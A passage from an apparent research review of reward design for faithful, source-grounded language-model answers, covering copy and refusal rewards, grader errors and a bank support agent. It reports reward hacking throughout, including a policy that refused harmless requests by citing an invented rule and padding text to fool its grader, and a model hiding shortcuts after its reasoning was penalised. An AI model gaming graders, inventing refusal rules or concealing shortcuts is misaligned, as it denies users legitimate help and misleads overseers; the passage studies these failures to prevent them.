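Human annotators also found an improvement, but a smaller one than the held-out grader did. For each of 250 questions from ELI5, a set of requests for plain explanations, they read one random authored sentence from the untrained Llama-3.1-8B and one from the ASC version. They judged 33.2 per cent of the untrained model's sentences unsupported and 24.8 per cent of the ASC version's, a relative drop of a quarter. The held-out grader found a drop of 38 per cent for the same model and questions. That grader counted a sentence as an error only at very high confidence, so its error rates are probably too low throughout.

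Whole answers did not clearly improve. One language-model judge preferred ASC's answers to the untrained model's 51 per cent of the time, and another did so 49 per cent of the time. People preferred ASC's answers in 22 pairs and the untrained model's in 12, with 41 ties, a difference that could be due to chance. But the judges rated the policies trained with the KL penalty or the copy penalty clearly below the untrained model, even though those policies' training reward had risen by 7 to 9 points.

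In ablations on Qwen3.5-9B, removing a part of the method usually brought back the exploit it was meant to stop. Without the copy test, the policy copied 33 per cent of its words, more than before training. Without the vacuity test, the vacuous share rose from 13 to 19 per cent, and the error rate on ExpertQA, a set of questions from specialists, doubled to 7.5 per cent. Going back to a single advantage for each answer produced more text but more errors on four of the five sets. Replacing the graded credit with a pass or fail raised the error rate on every set, but by less than the 1.1-point difference between two ASC runs on ASQA, so the graded credit may matter little.

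The copy test compares strings, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. A passage about Linux explains that an operating system is the first software a computer executes, loads itself into memory and begins managing the computer's resources. ASC's answer repeats these points in the same order with a few words changed, and earns credit for them. Shifted hacking is an obvious risk here, since the insurance model in an earlier section learned to break up copied sequences by mixing languages.

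The models did not learn to copy their sources in these runs. ASC produced fewer near-copies than the untrained model in 17 of the 20 settings, and fewer sentences just below the copying threshold. But each run lasted only 922 steps and used a KL penalty, and the models had at most nine billion parameters. Copying might still emerge in a longer run or a larger model.

### Copying as a remedy

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from the same observation in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*. They compared six models' answers in RAGTruth and noticed that the models that copied more from the passages hallucinated less, so they trained a policy to copy.

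For each question, the researchers generated three ordinary answers and three built from the passages. Of the three built from passages, one only reordered extracted sentences, one added linking sentences of up to 15 words, and one was revised repeatedly until it copied enough. Filters for support, relevance, fluency and copying removed weak candidates, and a language-model judge ranked the rest. The researchers then used DPO to train the policy to prefer the top-ranked answer, using only 365 questions.

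The main test was FaithEval, whose science questions come with passages altered to support a false answer. A model is marked correct if it gives the passage's answer. A Llama-3-8B trained this way scored 92.8 per cent, compared with 80.2 for the best rival method and 47.5 for GPT-4o. A model that answers from memory does badly on this test, and Long and colleagues found signs inside their trained model that it relied less on memory.

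These results depend on more than copying. Of the 365 training questions, 241 came from FaithEval, and the policy was tested on the rest of FaithEval. The researchers also appended the correct answer to the winning candidate and wrong answers to the other copying candidates. Without that step, accuracy on a different test often fell almost to the untrained model's level. Removing the copying candidates also lowered accuracy, but by less. On ConFiQA, which supplied no training questions, the method scored 81 to 87 per cent with Llama-3-8B, while the best rival method not trained on ConFiQA scored 74 to 81.

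According to both papers, copied text is rarely unsupported, but they define success differently. FaithEval tests whether the policy picks the answer that the passage gives, so a policy that copies the right sentence succeeds. *Copying Is Not Grounding* examines whether the policy can be trusted when it writes its own sentences, and copying provides no evidence about that.

The training methods also differ. Long and colleagues selected their examples for copying, relevance and fluency, and the policy learned from this fixed set, so it had little opportunity to find answers that scored better. The plain faithfulness reward did not test relevance, and training on it with GRPO gave the policy thousands of chances to shorten its answers.

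Copying helps most when a sentence in the source answers the question. PubMedQA contains questions about the findings of medical abstracts. Long and colleagues' training raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 75.5 to 86.9 per cent on questions where the expert annotators had initially agreed. On questions where they had initially disagreed, its accuracy rose only from 48.9 to 51.3 per cent, and a second Llama model got slightly worse. Long and colleagues also warn that the method works poorly with incomplete passages and will reproduce a source's errors and biases.

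Readers sometimes want the source's own words. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, surveyed 200 people and found that they preferred search engines to chatbots for high-stakes questions, largely because they could see where the information came from. The researchers then had people rate seven systems, ranging from lists of extracts to freely written answers. As the wording moved away from the sources, perceived usefulness rose by up to 200 per cent, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by up to 50 per cent and checking a citation took up to three times as long. Part of the fall in citations happened because the prompt for the freest version asked the model to add information.

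Quotation therefore suits a drug dose, a contract term or an insurance exclusion, where exact wording matters and the reader may need to check it. It works badly when the user wants a simpler explanation, and it can't by itself supply a conclusion that follows only from combining two sources. A quotation also needs quotation marks to be useful. In the system that Worledge and colleagues built, the marks show the reader which words come from the source, so the reader has to check only that the quotation is not out of context. The copied sentences in the GRPO experiment had no quotation marks.

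*Copying Is Not Grounding* seems too generous in suggesting that plain faithfulness rewards already produce verbatim quotation for anyone who wants it. The policy trained on one such reward wrote 14 words per answer and lost two-fifths of the reference answers. A designer who wants quotations would need to reward relevant ones. ASC would be the wrong choice because it gives a perfect quotation the same credit as an invention.

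### Rewarding the right refusals

ASC has the opposite fault to the copy penalty, because it leaves almost no room for refusing. The untrained models refused 575 questions in the tests, and Gemma judged that the passages did not answer 85 per cent of these. ASC answered most of the questions that the untrained models had rightly refused. Gemma rated the refusal better in about two-thirds of comparisons on those questions. ASC needs a separate reward for refusing, and such rewards are hard to set.

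The obvious scheme gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. *KARL* (Gao, Huang et al., 2026) shows how GRPO distorts these rewards. If seven of eight attempts at a hard question are wrong and one is a refusal, the refusal's advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. The advantages would be the same if the reward for a refusal were −0.99 instead of 0. Early in training, groups of attempts that contain only wrong answers and refusals outnumber the other groups that affect how often the policy refuses. The policy therefore learns to refuse before it learns to answer, and it stops learning once it refuses every question.

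Gao and colleagues make the reward for refusing depend on the group of attempts at the same question. If any attempt is correct, a refusal receives the same penalty as a wrong answer. If none is, a refusal receives the full reward. In a first stage of training, they reward only correct answers on part of the data so that the policy doesn't start refusing too early. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and had it answer from memory.

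| Reward | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Correct answers only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Depends on the group | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

Training with the new rule produces more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the untrained model gives. Compared with rewarding correct answers alone, it reduces correct answers by 13.6 points and wrong answers by 27 points. Lucky guesses also weaken the rule. If the policy is right one time in ten, 57 per cent of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one correct answer, and in those groups refusing is rewarded no more than guessing wrongly.

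Even on multiple-choice questions, how often a model refuses is sensitive to the size of a fixed refusal reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter Granite model on medical exam questions. With a refusal reward of −0.5 the model never refused, at −0.25 it refused 7 per cent of questions, and at 0.3 it refused all of them. On open-ended questions the same training did not reduce wrong answers, because the model refused too rarely for the reward to reinforce refusing.

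*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward that search agents get for refusing as training proceeds. A refusal earns more on questions that the agent is unlikely to get right. If the agent refuses more often across a batch than its estimated ability would justify, the refusal reward falls towards −1, and if it refuses too rarely, the reward rises towards 1. The designer therefore does not have to find one fixed refusal reward that works throughout training.

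None of these rules, as described, depends on whether the given passages contain the answer, which is what matters for retrieved evidence. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) labels each training question in advance as answerable or not from its passages. If the passages lack the answer, a refusal earns up to 1 and any attempt earns nothing. If they contain it, an attempt earns 0.5 and a refusal earns nothing. A correct statement adds another 0.5, and its citation adds or subtracts 0.5.

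Let q be the policy's estimate of the chance that the passages contain the answer. Refusing has an expected reward of about 1 − q. Attempting an answer with one correct, well-cited statement has an expected reward of 1.5q, so the policy should try whenever q exceeds 0.4. If the statement would be badly cited, the expected reward is only 0.5q, and q has to exceed two-thirds. The citation penalty therefore also discourages the policy from answering when it is unsure that the passages contain the answer.

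An ablation supports this. When Sim and colleagues removed the penalty for bad citations, two Qwen3 models answered nearly every question. On QAMPARI, where the passages contain answers to 29.5 per cent of the questions, Qwen3-8B's score for answering and refusing at the right times fell from 68.0 to 22.8, the same score that a model that never refuses would get.

With the full reward, Qwen3-8B answered 71 per cent of the ASQA questions, close to the 64 per cent that were answerable. But the reward did not work for every model. Qwen3-4B answered 99.6 per cent of the questions, and Llama-3.1-8B, which had refused almost everything before training, answered them all. These models all replied directly, and versions that reasoned before answering did better, typically attempting between 50 and 80 per cent. Training first on 300 answerable questions and then on 3,000 mixed ones produced better-judged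 refusals than either stage alone.

The reward classes a response as a refusal based on its similarity to a stock sentence, regardless of the reasoning behind it. When one trained model was asked who has scored the most goals in world football, its reasoning ended with Josef Bican as the answer, with 805 goals and two sources, but its final response was that it could not find an answer in the search results. Sim and colleagues added a reward for agreement between the reasoning and the final decision. Agreement rose by 8 per cent on average, but the overall score for correctness, citations and refusals fell slightly.

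## When the grader itself is wrong

Researchers have measured graders' accuracy, sensitivity to harmless edits and behaviour in training separately, and a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the others. A grader can be accurate on ordinary text and still score a summary higher when someone adds a meaningless phrase. Another can be accurate and unaffected by such phrases, yet fail after a policy has trained against it for a thousand steps.

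### Accuracy on ordinary text

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark tests responses to requests about a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens. A response counts as grounded only if the document supports every claim that needs support. Language models grade the responses, so Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, first compared possible graders with human labels on about 400 responses, trying seven sets of instructions with each grader. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) repeated the comparison with newer models on 320 responses. The error rates below for the newer models are calculated from the published precision and recall.

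| Grader | Instructions | Ungrounded responses accepted | Grounded responses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One verdict on the whole response | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | Structured format | 32% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | Structured format with double-check | 18% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best of seven | 45% | 11% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Best of seven | 56% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | Original | 72% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | Revised | 32% | 27% |
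| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Revised | 51% | 17% |

The first five rows and the last three use different responses, so comparing them doesn't show whether GPT-5 is a better grader than GPT-4o. Within each set, the wording of the instructions mattered at least as much as the choice of model. Stricter wording mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other.

Google chose GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the revised instructions, although they agreed with people on only 72 and 76 per cent of the responses. A grader that approved everything would have agreed with them on 79 per cent, because 252 of the 320 responses were grounded, but it would have been useless as a reward. Google therefore ranked the graders by a score that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded responses.

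Even if GPT-5's grading errors were random, a pass-or-fail reward from it would keep about 40 per cent of its strength with the revised instructions and 21 per cent with the original ones, according to the error formula in the first section.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared graders on four sets of summaries labelled by people. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good summaries accepted and the share of bad ones rejected. Guessing scores 50. Each grader judged the whole summary at once. HHEM and Bespoke-MiniCheck are the classifiers that supplied the rewards for the insurance model and for the copying experiment.

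| Grader | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 |

FaithBench is deliberately hard. It uses the 75 articles whose summaries earlier graders most often disagreed on. HHEM and GPT-4o were among those graders, which probably lowers their scores. But a policy in training also moves towards text on which its grader is unreliable, so the last column may be more relevant when the grader is used as a reward.

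Splitting summaries into claims before checking them raised HHEM's score on FaithBench from 52.6 to 66.7. But it lowered HHEM's score on AggreFact and made Bespoke-MiniCheck worse on three of the four sets.

Human-annotated examples produced a larger gain. Each FaithBench article has ten summaries, and Tamber and colleagues showed the grader nine of them, with people's notes on their errors, before it judged the tenth. The balanced accuracy of o3-mini rose to 84.0. Using this method for a reward would require annotated summaries of every training document, which is expensive, and the team did not train a policy with it.

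### Which errors graders miss

Even with those examples, the grader's errors were uneven. It accepted 19 per cent of summaries that people had marked as containing an unwanted addition or contradiction, and 60 per cent of summaries whose additions were true but missing from the article. The Google summariser that called Kevin O'Malley an ambassador made the same kind of error, and its grader usually missed such errors too. Training against such a grader does little to stop a policy from adding facts from memory, and an invented fact that sounds familiar might also pass.

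Graders show a similar weakness on legal text. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tested how well seven models judge whether a court decision supports a claim. GLM-4.7 wrongly found support for 9.55 per cent of the claims that the decision didn't mention, but for only 1.18 per cent of those it contradicted, the lowest rate of the seven models. The binary reward described earlier checks only for contradictions, so it relies on the judgement that graders make better.

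Graders also reject good claims, sometimes for reasons that favour copying the source's wording. *Peerify* (2026) checks claims from peer reviews against the papers under review. The grader made 150 errors on the part of the benchmark with the most certain labels. In 83 of them, it had the right passage but did not mark the claim as supported because the passage did not repeat some small detail word for word. In another 54, the search did not retrieve the passage.

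False rejections matter more when most text is already good. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), the newest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates of 6.5 to 19.2 per cent on Vectara's leaderboard in October 2026. Suppose 10 of 100 summaries contain an unsupported claim, and a grader catches 81 per cent of those and wrongly flags 13 per cent of the rest, as o3-mini did with human examples. It would flag about 8 bad summaries and 12 good ones, so most penalties would fall on good summaries. Random errors would cancel out over many updates, but if the grader tends to flag paraphrases, the policy will learn to quote instead.

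Long sources cause further errors. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) gave models texts of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens that always contained the evidence for a claim. Accuracy was typically lower at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens than at 2,000, though two Qwen3 models did worst at 4,000 tokens and then partly recovered. A designer can shorten the source by retrieving only the most relevant passages, but retrieval can also fail, and such failures caused 36 per cent of the errors in *Peerify*.

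Some benchmarks also take their correct answers from language models. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compares eight graders on 624 pairs of a statement and its citation, using labels from a council of six models. Graders judge relevance and support separately. In the paper's example, a report describes a Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one, so the page is relevant but does not support the statement. The council split on 378 verdicts, 263 on relevance and 115 on support. A grader that shares the council's mistakes will score higher on this test than it should.

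### Neutral text that raises the score

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested whether graders respond to support or to superficial features that tend to accompany it. They compared five specialised graders, all smaller or older than today's, with a prompted GPT-4o-mini. Each grader scored summaries for agreement with their sources.

The researchers first replaced summaries with short phrases that had no factual content. Four of the specialised graders, SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and an early MiniCheck, scored these phrases more than 0.2 points higher, on average, than the real summaries. When the researchers instead added the phrases to the end of a summary, its score rose by 0.10 to 0.15. In one example, which they chose because the increase was large, MiniCheck's score for a false claim about water rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

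Ramprasad and Wallace compared faulty summaries with versions that people had minimally corrected, and found that SummaC-Conv scored the corrected versions no higher. Appending a random sentence from the source to a faulty summary often raised the score at least as much as fixing the fault did. Using such a grader's score as a reward would therefore encourage dilution and copying, even without averaging over claims. Rephrasing a statement with a negation that kept its meaning often lowered the scores from MiniCheck and UniEval.

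The neutral phrases hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's scores, and it reliably scored corrected summaries higher. Its weakness was that it relied on facts learned in training. When an encyclopedia article had been altered to state something false, GPT-4o-mini sometimes scored a true summary that the article did not support above a false summary that the article did support. This happened in 3.1 per cent of cases, compared with 0.2 per cent of the equivalent cases with unaltered articles. These errors were rare but, like those on FaithBench, they favoured claims that were true but unsupported.

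Evidence from mathematics suggests that some later graders still have the first weakness. Lyu and colleagues gave graders 14 kinds of worthless answer to 471 problems, along with the correct solution for comparison. A grader built for this task, with only half a billion parameters, accepted each kind on at most 0.4 per cent of problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general model from 2026 that is about 70 times larger, accepted one kind on 84.7 per cent of problems and almost never accepted any other. A second general model from 2026 accepted each kind on at most 1.5 per cent. These figures cover final answers to maths problems, so they don't measure how often graders misjudge whether a source supports a claim. They do show that a larger or newer model is not necessarily a reliable grader, and that a grader can be sound except for a single flaw.

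### Training against a grader that reasons

Whether a policy finds such a flaw depends on training. The most informative experiments on this graded something other than whether a source supports a claim, so their percentages don't measure how often a support grader fails.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied graders that score a response's general quality from 0 to 9, based on helpfulness, accuracy and similar criteria. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the reference grader. It labelled the training data for smaller graders and later scored the policies trained against them. Some of the smaller graders gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first.

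Every policy trained against a grader that did not reason ended up reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score from their own grader, while their scores from the reference grader rose and then fell. Larger graders, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the fall, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

The reference grader's scores for policies trained against reasoning graders rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then fast. When the team read the responses, they found that an eight-billion-parameter Llama policy had learned to refuse harmless requests by citing a rule it had invented, and then to add text that presented the refusal as correct. All 100 responses they inspected followed this pattern. The reference grader kept giving such responses high scores even after the team rewrote its instructions to describe the trick.

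The trick also worked on a grader that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time, which put the policy above Gemini 2.5.

Agreement with the reference grader on ordinary responses did not predict any of this. A high final score in the table means that the policy satisfied the reference grader, and in the case above it did so by deceiving the grader.

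| Grader used in training | Agreement with reference | Policy's final score from reference |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, given checklists | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the reference | 89.3 | High |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the reference's examples | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the reference | 85.9 | High |

The last two graders agreed with the reference grader equally often, but training against them had opposite results. A likely explanation is that the graders trained on the reference's reasoning also learned its errors, so outputs that exploited those errors received undeserved scores from both. In that case, the hacking continued, but the reference grader failed to detect it.

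### A weak and a strong checklist grader

Mahmoud and colleagues graded medical and science answers against checklists. Their experiment, described in the first section, separates grader error from gaps in the checklist. To track grader error over time, they looked every 25 steps at the checklist items for which the policy had just started to earn credit, and calculated what share of that new credit three leading models from different companies unanimously rejected.

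With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share did not rise and stayed between 15 and 28 per cent. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak medical grader just as much as the main seven-billion-parameter policy did.

Tests before training would have understated the difference between the weak and strong graders. On ordinary answers, the weak grader gave wrong credit roughly two to four times as often as the strong one, depending on the subject. During training, it gave about seven times as much wrong credit.

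Both graders made the same kinds of errors in nearly the same proportions. In 36 per cent of cases, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement. In 35 per cent, it credited the answer with something it did not state, and in the rest it accepted a related idea or merely the right topic. A stronger grader makes fewer of these errors, but a designer should still expect every kind. A support grader could plausibly fail in the same ways, for example by approving a two-part claim when the source supports only one part.

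Switching from the weak grader to the strong one cut the fall in overall quality by more than half. The rest of the fall came from the checklists. About 90 per cent of their weight was on items that rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9 per cent was on items that rewarded avoiding a fault. During training with the strong grader, the share of inclusion items the model satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of avoidance items it satisfied fell slightly.

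### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu and colleagues tested their rule about which flaw a policy exploits first on a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, which trained on maths problems with the grader's verdict as its only reward. They multiply the two rates in the rule by the number of responses to get a quantity called exposure:

exposure = N · p · a

A worthless pattern's exposure is the average number of times per step that training would reward it at the start. It equals N × p × a, where N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of the untrained policy's responses that contain the pattern, and a is the share of those that the grader accepts. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that the policy produces 4 per cent of the time and the grader accepts 30 per cent of the time has an exposure of 3.1. One that the policy produces 1 per cent of the time and the grader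 accepts 90 per cent of the time has an exposure of 2.3. The first is therefore the greater danger, even though the grader rejects a larger share of the responses that contain it.

The model exploited the grader in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, while the pattern that the grader accepted most often came first in only six. The delay before exploitation roughly halved when exposure doubled. Exposure predicts only the first exploit. Once a pattern dominates the responses, another that the grader accepts more often can replace it.

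All 12 cases involved hard problems. GRPO explains why. When the grader accepts a share q of eight attempts, each accepted attempt has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

On hard problems, the vulnerable graders accepted about a fifth of all attempts early in training, so the advantage was nearly 2. On easy problems, they accepted almost two-thirds, and the advantage was about 0.7. A trick that fools the grader therefore earns a larger advantage on problems where honest attempts usually fail. By analogy, a support grader would be most at risk on questions where the policy seldom writes a supported answer, though this experiment did not test that.

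The conclusions are limited because the researchers added these patterns to the policy's fine-tuning data. They did so because the untrained policy wrote them only 19 times in 174,760 responses. Without the added data, the policy did not exploit the grader within 300 training steps. By contrast, ordinary models already copy, write vague sentences and refuse.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in checklist graders. The researchers therefore know which exploit to look for, but they can't learn from this setup which flaws a real grader has.

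### Better graders, retrained graders and patches

Replacing a weak grader with a strong one is the remedy with the clearest support. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies with each grader and tested them on HealthBench, which was not used for the reward and has different checklists. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. The strong grader costs substantially more to run. Reasoning graders are also expensive. Liu and colleagues needed as many machines for the grader as for training the policy.

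Retraining a grader to be more accurate can make it easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues tested several graders, including a small DeepSeek model and a version of it retrained to check maths answers. Retraining raised accuracy on ordinary answers from 93.3 to 97.9 per cent. But the retrained grader also accepted one worthless pattern on 63 per cent of problems, up from 13, and another on 61 per cent, up from 37. On hard problems, policies exploited the retrained grader in all three runs and the original in one. Gupta and Joshi cite a related result, in which a checklist grader did worse than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark but trained better policies.

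Fixing individual flaws in a grader delays exploitation only briefly. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had first exploited, the policy exploited a different one 10 and 20 steps later. The same thing happened with a support grader when the insurance model moved from copying to mixing languages. Penalising visible signs of cheating can also hide the cheating. Google reported in October 2026 that after an accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts less often and took more of them without mentioning them.

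### Measuring with a different grader

None of these failures would show up in the training reward, so a designer needs a separate measurement. The usual advice is to use a held-out grader from another model family. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own responses 3.23 per cent higher on average, so FACTS Grounding averages the scores of graders from different companies.

Graders also favour other models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) compared the support a candidate model received from a grader of its own family with the support the same model received from other graders. Holding the candidate fixed matters because a family with good models would otherwise look biased for preferring them. Accounting for the probability the grader assigned to the text removed 61 per cent of the effect, so graders seem to favour writing that resembles their own. A Qwen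 policy measured by a Qwen grader may therefore look better than it is, although the study compared fixed models and involved no training.

Using a grader from a different model family reduces this bias but can't guarantee independence. The policy that invented rules to justify its refusals was trained against a Qwen grader, but it also fooled GPT-4.1, perhaps because the Qwen grader had learned from another OpenAI model. Reading a sample of responses immediately revealed the invented rules.

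Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a check that needs no second grader. They put the checklist into the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable the same answers were under the policy without the checklist. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the checklist without being shown it. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking or grew again at about the point where the reference models' scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. A designer could stop training there. But the gap measures only how well the policy has absorbed the checklist, so it can't reveal a fault in the checklist. With the strong grader, the gap kept shrinking throughout, although the answers were getting worse by other standards.

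### Gradient regularisation

The last remedy changes how the policy learns, not the grader. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) assume that many grader errors are narrow. For example, a wrong answer might earn full marks with one odd kind of formatting but lose them if the formatting changes slightly. If true quality changes gradually between similar responses, a sharp peak in the reward must be partly error.

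Their method therefore subtracts a penalty for steepness:

expected reward − γ · ‖gradient of the expected reward‖²

The gradient measures how fast the reward changes as the policy's weights change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To apply the penalty, the program computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference between the two. In one set-up, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the responses. Unlike a KL penalty, the method lets the policy move far from its starting point, provided that the gradient is small where it ends up.

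The main test with a language-model grader used school maths problems. The grader was a small Qwen model that could see the correct answer. For comparison, the team trained policies with a program that checked answers exactly. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Training | 1.5B policy, model grader | 1.5B policy, exact check | 0.5B policy, model grader | 0.5B policy, exact check |
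|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| No regularisation | 1.9 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 52.1 |
| KL penalty | 55.5 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 44.2 |
| Gradient regularisation | 67.8 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 56.2 |

Without regularisation, the larger policy learned to exploit the grader with formatting and almost stopped solving problems. Gradient regularisation recovered most of the performance lost to the faulty grader and did clearly better than the KL penalty. Each result for the larger policy comes from a single run, and each result for the smaller one comes from three runs.

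The gradient also grew sharply when hacking began, so its size could serve as a warning. In a separate test with reward models trained on preferences, the method's lead was largest when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate reward model, the method did slightly worse than a KL penalty with a periodically updated reference model.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could favour a wrong answer if the grader's mistake covers a broad, flat region, and that it might then cause reward hacking. They did not see this in their experiments, but none of those tested whether a source supported the answer's claims. Copying and vagueness could plausibly cause this problem, because small changes to a copied or vague answer would leave the reward high, so a penalty on steepness would do little to discourage the policy from copying or being vague.

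## A customer-support agent trained and tested on live traffic

Most of the experiments so far ended with a benchmark score. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, published in November 2026, describes one that continued with real customers. T-Tech, a company that builds support software for a bank, trained a policy with a support term in its reward, revised the reward several times and then deployed the policy in the bank's support chat.

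The agent answers questions about a referral programme, in which customers earn bonuses for inviting friends. It can look up a customer's applications and offers and search a knowledge base of about 47,000 tokens, but it can't change any records. It ends its turn with a text answer, a clarifying question, a transfer to a human operator, or an exit to general support when the customer has moved on to another topic.

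### What the operators could see

Logs of old support chats show how experienced operators answered customers, but imitating them can teach an agent to make things up, because operators can open internal records that the agent can't. Suppose an operator checks such a record and correctly tells a customer, "Your bonus will arrive on Friday." A policy trained to imitate that reply learns to name a payment day, and since it can't see the record, it has to invent one.

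To find out how common this was, T-Tech used a checker built on GPT-5.2 to split 2,760 operator replies into 8,680 factual claims and compare each claim with the knowledge base and the recorded results of the agent's tools. It found full support for 74.8 per cent of the claims, but only 54.8 per cent of the replies had no unresolved claims. About half of the claims without full support concerned missing or incomplete customer records, and most of the others relied on rules and procedures missing from the knowledge base. Few of the claims without full support seem to have been mistakes, since a manual review put operator errors at no more than about 5 per cent of the examples inspected.

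The figure of a quarter probably overstates the share of unsupported claims. The team had tuned the checker to flag too much rather than too little. On 100 examples, it caught 90 per cent of the unsupported claims, but only 66 per cent of its flags were right. If those rates held for all the claims, the true share would be about 18 per cent.

Some of the gaps could be closed by adding missing rules to the knowledge base. For example, one operator had said that a referral's status updates within 96 hours. The checker couldn't find this anywhere, so an editor added it. For the remaining gaps, the team first tried rewriting the operators' replies without the unsupported claims and fine-tuning on those. The resulting policy addressed the customer's need in only 55.2 per cent of test conversations, compared with 80.4 per cent for a policy fine-tuned on worked examples from GPT-5.5. This was probably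 because the deleted claims had often answered the customer's question.

### Precision multiplied by coverage

For reinforcement learning, the team kept the operators' replies but used them only as checklists. The policy, Qwen3.6-27B, made eight attempts at each of 4,270 past conversations and received the reward

reward = min(1, p · (0.3 + 0.7c) + 0.2 · p · q) · rules · length

Precision, p, measures how well the evidence the agent retrieved in that conversation supports its claims. Coverage, c, measures how many of the operator's verified claims the answer includes, and the program normally lowers c if the answer misses what the customer wanted. The retrieval bonus depends on q, the share of the necessary knowledge-base sections the agent opened. The last two factors are penalties and never exceed 1. A GPT-5.5 grader compares all eight attempts before it scores p and c, so both are ratings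 rather than exact counts.

Coverage includes only verified claims, so the policy gets no credit for repeating an operator's statement about a record it can't access. A true claim the policy learned in training also lowers precision if nothing it retrieved supports it.

Earlier versions of the reward used the F1 score of precision and coverage instead of p · (0.3 + 0.7c). The table compares the two formulas on a complete but unreliable answer and a more careful, partial one.

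| Reward before penalties | Precision 0.6, coverage 1.0 | Precision 0.9, coverage 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.750 | 0.643 |
| p · (0.3 + 0.7c) | 0.600 | 0.585 |
| F1 with full retrieval bonus | 0.870 | 0.823 |
| p · (0.3 + 0.7c) with full retrieval bonus | 0.720 | 0.765 |

F1 scores the unreliable answer 0.107 higher than the careful one. The new formula cuts that lead to 0.015. Adding the retrieval bonus, which is multiplied by precision, puts the careful answer ahead. Under F1, even the full bonus would not be enough.

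The two formulas differ more when coverage is low. If an answer includes only a fifth of the operator's verified claims, raising its precision from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 0.027 under F1 and 0.132 under the new formula. So F1 gives a policy that misses most of the verified claims little extra reward for inventing fewer claims.

The formula also stops rewarding gains in precision above 0.83 when an answer has full coverage and the agent has opened every section it needed. The sum has then reached its ceiling of 1, so removing the last unsupported claims earns nothing. The researchers suspected the same ceiling when hallucinations rose from 26.7 to 30.7 per cent after they doubled the weight of the bonus in an F1 version of the reward.

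Several special cases deal with refusal and evasion. An answer without factual claims can't score above 0.6 for precision. A transfer or an exit earns nothing unless the customer seems to have asked for a person or no look-up was needed. An honest refusal of a request that the sources can't answer counts as at least half covered, so it can earn 0.39 before penalties without stating any facts. Meta's reward for long answers had no such allowance.

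Training used no KL penalty. Omitting it has often led to bad results in other work in this field, but this training lasted only 40 steps, and the reward had more terms than most to keep the policy from drifting.

### Ten versions of the policy

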